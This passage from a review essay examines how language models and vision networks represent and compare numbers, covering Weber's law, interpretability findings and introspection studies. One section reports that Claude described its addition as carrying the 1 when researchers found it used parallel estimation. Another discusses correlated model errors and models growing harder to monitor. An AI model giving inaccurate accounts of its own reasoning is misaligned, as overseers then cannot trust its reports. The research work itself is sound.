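The frequency estimate could also be wrong for these models because they learned from much more than one collection of web pages, including code and books. People often write small numbers as words and large ones as numerals, so a count limited to numerals would make small numbers look rarer than they are. A single exponent also describes the frequencies only roughly. Cacioli found that leading digits came within one or two percentage points of Benford's law, under which about 30 percent of numbers start with 1. Under a smooth curve with an exponent of 0.77, only about a quarter would. The real frequencies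 must therefore differ from the curve, perhaps because writers favour round numbers such as 10 and 100.

Cacioli offers two other explanations. The first is that models lack the biological limits that restrict neurons. Ganguli and Simoncelli's equations give this idea little support, because the number of neurons and their total firing rate change the overall precision but not the shape of the scale. Removing those limits should therefore not increase compression. The second explanation is that numbers share the hidden state with everything else the model represents, which leaves them little room. This is possible, but it does not explain why large numbers in particular would be squeezed together.

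Efficient coding may also be the wrong theory for language models, because their training rewards them for predicting the next token, not for preserving the sizes of numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that text-embedding models were not clearly and consistently better with frequent numbers than with rare ones. This is only indirect evidence against the theory, because the researchers inferred frequency from the lengths of the numbers' vectors and measured task performance rather than the spacing between numbers.

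### Differences in noise

An internal scale produces errors only if its positions are noisy. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much the hidden state for each number varied across five sentences in three models. This spread shrank as the numbers got larger, whereas Cacioli treats spread that grows in proportion to the number as typical of biological systems. Along the main direction of size in the two instruction-trained models, the fitted trend implies that the spread at 1,000 is about a quarter of the spread at 1. Cacioli concludes that learning from text can produce the compression found in brains but not their pattern of noise.

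But only the linear model of the human scale needs noise that grows with the number, while the logarithmic model needs constant noise. When Cacioli removed the shift that each sentence caused in all numbers alike, the spread over the whole hidden state was close to what the logarithmic model needs, falling by at most about 6 percent from 1 to 1,000. The steeper decline along the size direction comes from a separate measure without this correction.

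The spread Cacioli measured reflects the effect of context. Cacioli acknowledges that it is not random noise, since a model normally produces the same hidden state every time it reads the same sentence, whereas a person may respond differently each time. The spread was larger for more frequent numbers (a rank correlation of about 0.84), and Cacioli suggests this is because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. But smaller numbers are generally more common, so this correlation cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of size.

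### Which numbers occur together

Another explanation for the scale depends on which words occur together rather than on how common each one is. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied simple word-embedding models, which learn one fixed vector per word. If *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the frequencies of two words, and *P*(*i*, *j*) is how often they appear near each other, these models learn vectors whose products approximate

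log( *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*)·*P*(*j*)) )

The team proved that if this quantity depends only on how far apart two words are on some underlying scale, the vectors form a smooth curve made of waves. Months form a circle because December is next to January, while years form an open curve. The slowest waves have the largest amplitude, so a weighted sum of a few of them can recover a word's approximate position.

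The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. The months still formed a circle in the right order when the researchers removed the information about which months occur together. Other words can supply the missing information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and treats repeating sequences such as months as a special case.

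Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states, but not the sizes of numbers. Their theory would produce even spacing if the association between two numbers depended on their difference, and a logarithmic scale if it depended on their ratio. For years and months, they found that association falls off exponentially with distance. If it did the same with logarithmic distance between numbers, the association between *m* and *n* would be

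exp( −|ln *m* − ln *n*| / σ ) = (smaller / larger)^(1/σ)

where σ controls how quickly the association fades. With σ = 1, this is the same ratio that best predicted the similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected from language models.

Writers could create a compressed number scale in text by using "10 or 20" in much the same way as "100 or 200". Rinaldi and Marelli argued in 2020 that the use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law. If they are right, language models may learn a compressed scale from the people who wrote their training text. The resemblance between models and people would then be weaker evidence that each had found the same solution independently.

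### An experiment to separate the explanations

Small numbers are more common than large ones, have fewer digits and appear in different contexts, so researchers cannot fully separate these causes by studying models that are already trained. Cacioli acknowledges not having changed how often numbers appear in the training text. Researchers could do this by training several copies of a model on altered text. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the compressed scale if that explanation is the only cause.

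| Explanation | All numbers made equally common | Numbers placed at random, frequencies kept | Each number given a new symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each number | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Numbers' contexts | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Digit count | Remains | Remains if the model reads digits | Disappears |

If compression required the limits of biological neurons, none of the copies would have a compressed scale. The models already tested are evidence against such a requirement, at least for written numbers, but networks have limits of their own, such as the size of their hidden state.

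Researchers could make the first change without disturbing the numbers' contexts much by hiding randomly chosen mentions of common numbers until 3 appeared as rarely as 800. Hiding half the mentions of 3 would halve both its frequency and how often it appears near any other word, so the ratio in Karkada and colleagues' formula would stay the same.

No published study seems to have made this change and then measured compression. Fu and colleagues came closest. They trained 300-million-parameter transformers on altered versions of the same 10 billion tokens. In one version, they replaced every number with another drawn at random according to the original frequencies, which removed any connection between a number and its context. The embeddings still had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but a probe could no longer identify a number's last digit better than chance. In another version, they moved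 whole sequences of numbers from one text to another, which kept the order of the numbers but not the words around them. The probe's accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above chance.

These results show that frequency alone can leave a visible pattern in embeddings without giving the model usable information about digits. They do not show whether the same is true of size, because Fu and colleagues measured repeating patterns rather than compression. The team has released its models, so others could measure the spacing of numbers in the version with random placement. A compressed scale there would be strong evidence for the frequency explanation.

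Experiments with people have come closer to the test. In Krajcsi and colleagues' experiment with new symbols, the size effect depended on how often each symbol appeared. However, frequency could affect how quickly people recognise a symbol without changing any internal scale. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* describes another experiment, in which people compared the averages of two sets of numbers drawn from either a narrow or a wide range. Their judgements were less precise with the wide range, but the loss of precision was smaller than the increase in range. Efficient coding predicts this kind of adjustment, because a system with limited resolution has to spread that resolution over more values when the range is wide.

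### Networks that look at dots

Animals and infants can compare quantities without reading, so text statistics cannot explain all compressed number scales. Several groups have looked for number representations in networks that process only images. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) credits Stoianov and Zorzi with the first such model, published in 2012. Their network had two layers between its input and output. They reported that it became sensitive to number by learning from images, without being told how many objects each contained. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues examined a network built to recognise objects. Some of its units each responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, and their responses closely resembled those of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex.

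In 2021, Kim and colleagues found number-tuned units in an untrained network. Its connections had random strengths, so it could not have learned that small numbers are common. They traced the tuning to combinations of units whose activity rises as the number of dots increases and units whose activity falls. Number-tuned units in a trained network are therefore weak evidence that it adapted to how often it saw each quantity.

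A vision network can have tens of thousands of units, so if researchers test them all on a small set of images, some will seem to prefer a particular number by chance. Testing the selected units on new images, with different dot sizes and layouts, reduces the risk of mistaking these chance results for real number preferences.

In *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023) tested networks on a task from animal research in which the participant learns a small and a large quantity and then classifies the quantities in between. Networks with designs specific to vision made the fewest errors, and their responses often changed with quantity much as those of people and animals do. But even the strongest networks failed when the test images differed from the training images in certain ways, so a human-like response curve did not mean that a network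 had learned a general concept of quantity.

Learning seems to improve the representation of number in some networks. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) trained 144 networks on unlabelled images and then had them compare arrays of dots. Number influenced their choices most, but the size and spacing of the dots also biased them, as in people. After training, the networks separated number from these other properties more clearly than before and compared arrays more accurately. Random connections may therefore provide a rough sensitivity to number that experience refines.

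### A small network that compares numbers

A network can also show a distance effect without any compression. The network that Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang (2022) describe in *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* receives two numbers as uncompressed input values, so 8 enters as 8. Six learned connections, including two that provide a constant, lead to two outputs, one for each side. A separate decision stage repeatedly adds a small part of each output to a running total and stops when the totals differ by a set amount. The number of cycles serves as the network's response time.

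The researchers trained 20 copies of the network on the 72 ordered pairs of different digits from 1 to 9, which took about ten passes through the pairs on average. The copies made larger errors and took more cycles when the numbers were close, or when the ratio of the smaller to the larger was high. On numbers they had not been trained on, their accuracy was 97 percent for two-digit numbers, 93 percent for four-digit numbers and 90 percent for negative numbers.

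Shultz and colleagues argue that the compression of the number line could emerge from this kind of learning, without being built in. Their own analysis of the network suggests otherwise. For each output, the connections from the two numbers ended up with nearly equal strengths and opposite signs, so the output depends mainly on

β × (left number − right number)

where β is a positive constant. On this formula, comparing 1 with 2 is exactly as hard as comparing 8 with 9. The network therefore explains a distance effect but gives no clear reason for a size effect.

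The ratio effect probably appeared because difference and ratio are closely related among small numbers. Shultz and colleagues calculated a correlation of −0.84 between them for the digits 1 to 9, and they warn that studies could easily confuse the two effects. To separate the effects, they would have needed to compare pairs with the same difference but different ratios. The network is still a useful counterexample, because a system with an evenly spaced scale can appear to have a ratio effect when tested only on single digits.

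### Vision-language models in 2026

Researchers can study dots and written numbers in the same system by using vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on 10,800 artificial images containing between 1 and 100 objects. The models had to choose the correct number from a list. The four strongest models averaged 78 percent correct, and the other three averaged 21 percent.

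The four strongest models scored 95 percent on images with 1 to 4 objects, 86 percent with 5 to 20, and 52 percent with more than 20. This decline does not follow Weber's law, although it looks like a human size effect. The researchers spaced the larger quantities by roughly constant ratios (18, 29, 46 and 74, for example), so Weber's law predicts no decline. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, a person who estimated without counting would be right about 68 percent of the time for the quantities from 5 to 18, and about 74 percent for those from 29 to 100. The models' average relative error also rose from 4 to 17 percent, whereas under Weber's law it would stay roughly constant. Above 50 objects, all the models tended to guess too low.

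Some models may also have used cues other than number. When the researchers kept the total area of the objects constant, the weaker models' accuracy rose from 20 to 32 percent. In those images, the objects were smaller when there were more of them, so the size of a single object was a clue to how many there were.

Probes could identify the number of objects from early layers of the models' image-processing part. The stronger and weaker models differed more in later layers, where the language part turns this information into an answer. Fu, Li and colleagues therefore also examined how the language parts represented the written numbers 1 to 100. In the four strongest models, a logarithmic curve explained 95 percent of the variation in the numbers' positions along the main direction, compared with 73 percent for a straight line. In the other three, the logarithmic curve explained 43 percent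 on average.

This does not establish that a logarithmic scale helps a model count. The stronger models were mostly larger and newer, and could have counted better for many other reasons. InternVL3-1B had a fairly clear logarithmic arrangement, with the curve explaining 84 percent of the variation, but its accuracy of 16 percent was the lowest of the seven models.

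## Whether people can follow a model's method of comparing numbers

Some of the methods researchers have found in networks resemble how people are thought to compare numbers, and others do not. This resemblance does not determine whether people can understand a method. An unfamiliar method can be simple enough to follow, and a description in familiar terms can be wrong about what the network does.

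### What a good explanation needs

A good explanation of how a model compares numbers is short enough to grasp, predicts what the model will do with new numbers, and names parts of the model that change the answer when researchers alter them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw similar criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider an explanation valid only if it makes testable predictions and traces a chain of causes inside the network. To choose between valid explanations, they give most weight to simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

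log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where the first term measures how well *E* fits the data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. An edit therefore has to improve the fit by more than the complexity it adds.

Weber's law can easily be adjusted to fit Llama's answers. Cacioli measured accuracies of 75 percent for the closest pairs and 89 percent for the most distant, and no single Weber fraction fits both on its own. A Weber fraction of about 0.04 does reproduce both if we assume that Llama misreads 22 percent of the questions and answers those at random. This is weak support for the law, because two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two results. The fitted Weber fraction is also well below the human range.

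The table applies the three criteria to four accounts of how models handle quantities.

| Account | Length | New cases | Parts that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber's law, for Llama 3 8B | One number | Too pessimistic for close pairs, too optimistic for distant ones | None named |
| "Greater than", for GPT-2 (Hanna and colleagues) | Two words | Wrong when a sentence calls for an earlier year | Attention heads and MLPs |
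| Positions on a plane, for Qwen2.5-7B (Hindupur and colleagues) | A few sentences | Untested on pairs such as 54 and 55 | Directions and neurons |
| Rotated curves, for Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks (Gurnee and colleagues) | Several paragraphs | Helped researchers find text that misleads the model | Directions that hold the character count |

The most familiar of the four descriptions, the "greater than" label, leads to a wrong prediction. The account of Claude's line breaks led to a successful one, although it is the least familiar and takes the longest to explain.

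An unfamiliar method can still be simple, however. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, calls the helix method of addition that Kantamneni and Tegmark described "genuinely strange". Few people add this way, but anyone who can read a clock can follow the part that deals with last digits. The ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, so in 36 + 59 the last digits, 6 and 9, are at 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees is the position of 5, the last digit of 95.

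### When Claude explained its own addition

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate can be off by a few units without causing an error.

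The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum, such as when Claude had to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, so the feature affects the last digit of the answer.

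When asked how it had reached 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found Claude using the two parallel processes instead. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. They found no sign that carrying produced the answer, though their tools capture only part of what happens inside the model and could have missed some carrying.

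Other networks may be closer to the school method. Small transformers trained only on addition can learn to carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models use separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units digits, and presents this as evidence that they don't rely only on loosely connected shortcuts. A description of carrying could therefore be roughly true of one model and false of another.

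*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in multiplication, where models explain the textbook method but produce answers by completing patterns. Every problem a transformer can solve in one forward pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. Multiplying whole numbers is also in TC⁰, so the paper is mistaken when it argues that a transformer cannot multiply exactly in one pass because multiplication lies outside that class. Comparing whole numbers is easier still, so the argument gives no reason to think that a model could not compare digits from the left.

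The same mismatch could arise when models compare numbers. A chatbot asked how it determined that 71 is larger than 55 will probably answer that 7 tens are more than 5 tens, because textbooks explain it that way. It could give this explanation whether it had compared digits, positions on a scale or both. The explanation would correctly show why 71 is larger, but it would be poor evidence of how the model compared the numbers.

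### What people can report about their own thinking

People also misdescribe how they think. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people did not notice what had influenced them, or that anything had. In one, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had written freely tended to move towards the view in the essay, but reported that they had held this view a week earlier. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their behaviour by asking what would plausibly have caused it, and that these explanations are correct when the real cause is plausible. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well, since carrying is a plausible way to get 95.

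Nisbett and Wilson thought it was already clear that people have almost no awareness of how their perception and memory work. People probably have little awareness of how they compare two digits either, because the comparison takes only about half a second. Nobody perceives their own Weber fraction, so psychologists have to calculate it from many answers. If asked how they know that 62 is larger than 47, people would probably mention the tens digits. This answer would be incomplete, because the unit–decade compatibility effect shows that the units digits also influence them.

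People are better at describing how they make everyday choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then say how much each had mattered to them. The reported weights correlated with the weights that best explained the choices, at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, so the participants must have known something their choices did not reveal.

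The participants seemed less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had considered only the most important one, than about the weights they had given them. The link between reported and actual methods was 0.22 to 0.27 on a standardised scale, although the researchers measured this differently from the weights. The same problem arises when people compare numbers, because the dispute is about the method they use.

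Morris and colleagues give the steps of mental arithmetic as an example of something people are conscious of. If they are right, a person who reports carrying the 1 probably did carry it. Claude's explanation sounds human, but it is therefore less reliable than the same words from a person would be.

### Whether models can report their internal processes

Researchers do not yet seem to have asked models how they compare numbers and checked the answers against the models' internal workings. In the closest test, *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 invented characters. Each character gave randomly chosen weights to five attributes, such as a flat's size and ceiling height. The training examples did not include these weights.

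The models' reports of the weights then correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually guided their choices. Versions without this training scored close to zero, so common sense could not explain the result. Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for characters not covered in this second round. It also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not taught them.

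A correlation of 0.75 means that the reports account for a little over half of the variation in the weights. The weights show what influenced a choice, but not the steps that led to it. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, because learning the preferences might also have taught them how to answer questions about those preferences.

A similar test could use quantities with units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* estimated how strongly the number and the unit each affect a model's preference. Researchers could ask the same model how much it relies on each when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, then compare its reply with the estimate.

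*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a reply, even if accurate, is introspective only if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for this causal link in models trained to make simple choices. In models whose reports matched their behaviour, the preferences appeared in the same place as the apparent source of the reports. The method can distinguish groups of models but cannot yet show whether a particular model's report is genuine.

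Other researchers alter a model's internal state and test whether the model can detect the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models could sometimes detect a concept added to their hidden states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether this shows that a model monitors its own states. They added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported this as an internal disturbance, even when asked to tell the two apart. The models may detect only that something is unusual.

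Two later studies reached different results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and none could detect whether their computation had been changed. Their combined score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) disturbed one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B processed them. The model identified the disturbed sentence 89.6 percent of the time when the disturbance was four times the usual size of the hidden state and applied at the earliest layer. Accuracy fell to 37.7 percent at layer 6. The studies may disagree because they differed in model size, strength of disturbance and type of question.

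Both studies also found that probes could read information that models failed to report. Early in OLMo's training, a probe located the disturbed sentence 98.3 percent of the time while the model was still guessing. Even before training, when the network's connections were random, the probe did better than chance. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that locating a disturbance may be an easy task that reveals little about whether a model can explain its reasoning. In Ferrara's experiments, a model trained to report disturbances became almost perfect at it. Similarly, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports that training closed most of the gap between probes and the models' own answers.

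Training can also teach models to describe more specific parts of themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe what activates its features and to predict how patching would change its output. Its feature descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and up to 74 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

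Li and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to a model's privileged access to its own internals. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77 when it described the features of Llama-3.1-8B, so similar internal representations may matter more than being the same model. Their method would suit number comparison, because researchers could train Qwen to predict its answer when they replace the position of 12 with that of 99. If the model succeeded, it would be describing the effects of its own parts rather than repeating a textbook explanation.

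### Familiar words and new concepts

Psychological terms are useful for describing models because they come with theories that people already know how to test. The idea of a number line led researchers to look for ordered directions in hidden states. Llama's accuracy was a poor match for the curve that Weber's law predicts, which a single accuracy score would not have shown.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that describing models with existing words encourages researchers to see human concepts where there are none. Their example is a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity depends on whether a text is positive or negative. They would give its concept a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment. They assume that people and machines have different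 concepts, so their examples illustrate this view more than they test it.

Calling a model's arrangement of numbers a "mental number line" can mislead, because it suggests that the arrangement shares the other properties of the human scale. Cacioli found that hidden states varied less for larger numbers, whereas in one common account of human number sense, noise grows with the number. The term "distance effect" can also mislead if it suggests a noisy scale when the model's difficulty actually comes from conflicting numbers and units.

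The experiments that exposed these differences often began with a borrowed theory. A new label would not have revealed either difference. Renaming GPT-2's "greater than" circuit would warn readers to be careful, but only an experiment could show where the old name misleads.

Defenders of existing vocabulary can also reply that a longer description in ordinary words is enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such descriptions may be possible, but object that they are cumbersome and hard to combine, just as conversation would be cumbersome without the word "house". This objection is weak for Qwen's comparison of two numbers, which can be described in a few sentences about positions on a plane. It is stronger for Claude's line breaks, where a short name for the rotated curves would save a paragraph each time.

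There is some evidence that people can learn new concepts from a machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal states for directions linked to particular plans, then kept those that contained information missing from human games and helped another AI system choose moves. In one position, most players would capture with a rook, while AlphaZero moves its queen to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

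Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and then tried again. All four chose moves like AlphaZero's more often afterwards. The study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because it tested only four players and excluded concepts that were hard to teach. Learning which moves to play is also different from learning how the network finds them.

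Qwen's method is far easier to follow than AlphaZero's chess. A student who can read a graph could picture each pair of numbers as a point and see that a diagonal line separates the two possible answers. People cannot yet learn how Qwen handles close pairs such as 54 and 55, because the patching experiments did not include them.

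## Whether human-like comparison makes errors easier to foresee and catch

Suppose a company uses a language model to compare doses, prices or distances, and an employee has time to check only some of its answers. Code could check every comparison of plain numerals. But if the model recalled the quantities, estimated them or took them from a text, checking each answer takes a person some work, so the employee would want to know in advance where errors are likely.

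### Choosing which answers to check

If the model's errors followed Weber's law, the employee would need only a rough idea of the ratio between the two quantities. The table shows the error rates that the logarithmic formula predicts for a Weber fraction of 0.2.

| Larger quantity divided by smaller | Predicted errors |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 43% |
| 1.1 | 37% |
| 1.25 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.7% |

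With 200 comparisons at each of these ratios, the model would make about 220 errors. Checking the 400 closest pairs would catch about 160 of them, compared with about 88 for 400 random pairs.

This strategy would work much less well with Llama 3 8B. In Cacioli's test, the model was wrong on 25 percent of the pairs that differed by a factor of 1.05 and on 11 percent of those that differed by a factor of 3. Suppose 1,000 comparisons include 100 of the close pairs and 900 of the distant ones. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, practically all the errors would be among the close pairs. At Llama's measured error rates, 25 errors would be among the close pairs and 99 among the distant ones. An employee who checked only the close pairs would therefore find a fifth of the errors, which is still about twice as many as 100 random checks would find.

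Checking close calls can fail completely when errors don't depend on ratio. In the test-tube problem, the smaller Llama models often chose a concentration that shared digits with the target, even when the other was far closer in value. An employee looking for close calls would skip such a case. It would be better to check cases where the option further away in value looks more like the target.

Conflicts between numbers and units cause errors mainly when the quantities are nearly equal, so checking close pairs would find most of these errors. But the employee would also waste time on close pairs in the same unit, which may be easy for the model.

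Errors caused by the prompt's format can occur at any ratio between the numbers. Llama-2-7B copied the answer position from its example and was wrong about half the time, however far apart the numbers were. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports a weaker bias of this kind in a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The bias remained even when the prompt contained five examples with the correct answer in alternating positions.

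The employee could catch position errors without a theory of what causes them by asking each question twice, with the numbers swapped the second time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a similar check on pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this is clear even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. The check misses consistent mistakes, such as always ranking 9.11 above 9.9. In tests on general true-or-false claims, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed 30 to 78 percent of the errors that two models shared, depending on the data.

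Researchers have observed all of these error patterns when models compare quantities. A person who knows about the patterns might catch more errors, but no published study seems to have tested this.

### The case for human-like models

People already have a rough sense of which comparisons are hard. If a model made its errors on the same comparisons, reviewers could rely on that sense instead of studying each model's error rates. Psychologists have also already developed tests of number comparison, which are useful even if a model turns out not to be human-like.

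A more ambitious argument is that networks with human-like representations learn better and cope better with unfamiliar data. Much of it goes back to Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "Is it more like A or more like B?" Suppose the student's own sense of similarity would give the opposite answer to a fraction ε of these questions. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is then

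1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

This is 1 when the two always agree, about 0.53 when they disagree on a tenth of the questions, and 0 when they disagree on half. It rises back to 1 when they always disagree, because the student can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, in which models that represent things very much as people do, or very differently, learn new categories from few examples better than models in between.

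Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements by 1,200 people, and found a U-shaped relationship between how human-like a model was and how well it performed. On photographs chosen because they fool most models, the five most human-like models were right 60 percent of the time, the five closest to average human-likeness 10 percent, and the five least human-like 31 percent. Similarity to people accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in how well models learned a category from one example.

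The match with the theory is loose. In the theory, the worst case is a model that disagrees on half of the questions, but the researchers measured how far each model was from the average model, which may not be the one that disagrees on half. The models also differed in size, design and training, any of which could affect both human-likeness and performance. One family of models, BEiT, was very unlike people but learned well from few examples.

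*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence because the researchers changed the models' representations directly. They trained a network to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three images, used it to label many more images, and trained other vision models on the labels. Learning from one example per category improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. Accuracy on photographs that most models misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The work was later published in *Nature* (Google DeepMind, 2025).

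For images from broadly different categories, the original models' uncertainty was almost unrelated to how long people took to choose, with correlations of at most 0.18. After the training, the correlations were about 0.5. A reviewer who found one of these choices difficult would therefore have some reason to expect the trained model to be uncertain too, though a correlation of 0.5 would still leave many exceptions.

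### From images to numbers

None of these experiments involved comparing quantities. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether their result extended to images of handwritten digits, and found a weaker link with human-likeness than for photographs of objects or clothes. But the models only had to recognise the shape of each digit, so the task reveals little about how they would judge the size of the number it represents.

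There is also reason to expect less benefit with numbers, because 55 is larger than 54 whatever anyone thinks, whereas whether a lizard is more like a fish or a plant depends partly on how people group things. A model that compared numbers exactly would become less accurate if training gave it a Weber fraction of 0.2. Sucholutsky and Griffiths similarly argue that in fields such as protein folding, a model should match the physical or mathematical laws involved rather than human representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgement has flaws that a technical system should not necessarily copy.

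*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* describes the nearest experiment on numbers, an unsuccessful attempt to improve models' comparisons by training them to represent each number's size more accurately. The researchers did not use human judgements as the target, so the experiment did not test human-likeness. The claim that a more human-like number scale would make language models more reliable is therefore an extrapolation.

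### Errors that people and models share

Resemblance to people can also create false confidence. Llama had an 11 percent error rate at a ratio of 3, but an overseer who sees that a model is less accurate on close pairs might assume that it is nearly perfect on distant ones, as people are. Models can add to this false confidence by explaining a comparison in textbook terms that do not describe what they did.

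A different problem arises if the resemblance is real. In a choice between two numbers there is only one wrong answer, so a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the model will agree with it and notice nothing. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often this happens. If two checkers have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong in a share of cases equal to

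*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

If two checkers have error rates of 10 and 5 percent and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5 percent of cases. If the more accurate checker is wrong only where the other one is, both are wrong in 5 percent of cases, ten times as often.

A shared ratio effect would create such a correlation by itself. Suppose a model and a reviewer both have a Weber fraction of 0.2, and half of the pairs have a ratio of 1.05 and half a ratio of 2. Each would be wrong on about 22 percent of the pairs. Even if their errors were independent at each ratio, both would make most of their errors on the close pairs, so their errors would have a correlation of about 0.26. The reviewer would repeat 42 percent of the model's errors. A reviewer with the same error rate whose errors were spread evenly over all the pairs would repeat only 22 percent.

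Whether human-like errors are easier to catch depends on how the reviewer checks. People make few errors comparing written numbers, even when they answer quickly, and a reviewer with time or a calculator would make almost none. Such a reviewer only needs to know where to look, and a human-like pattern of errors would help with that. The shared ratio effect is a danger when the reviewer also has to estimate, for example when judging which of two photographs shows the larger crowd. A reviewer may not foresee a stranger error, such as a model confusing 785 with 685 because of their digits, but would easily spot it.

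No published study seems to have measured how strongly people's errors correlate with models' errors when both compare numbers. Most of the evidence compares models with each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

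More capable models also seem to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this pattern even after accounting for the agreement that higher accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Choosing a checker from another developer may help less than this suggests. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families. With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent instead of 9.8, and with another kind of probe it was no lower. The accuracy of each checker mattered more than its family. The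 claims included some comparisons of numbers, but the researchers did not report those results separately.

These studies show that a second model is not an independent reviewer, but they do not show whether a person would be. People might share some of the models' errors, because models learned from human writing, but avoid those caused by tokenization or prompt format. To find out, researchers could give people and models the same comparisons and see which ones each got wrong. The test would need pairs that are equally close in value but differ in whether they share digits or have conflicting units. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether shared errors came from a shared sensitivity to ratio or from something else.

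### Reading the comparison from hidden states

Another option is to use a probe to read the comparison from the model's hidden states instead of relying on its answer. This has become more attractive as models need less written reasoning that people can inspect. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

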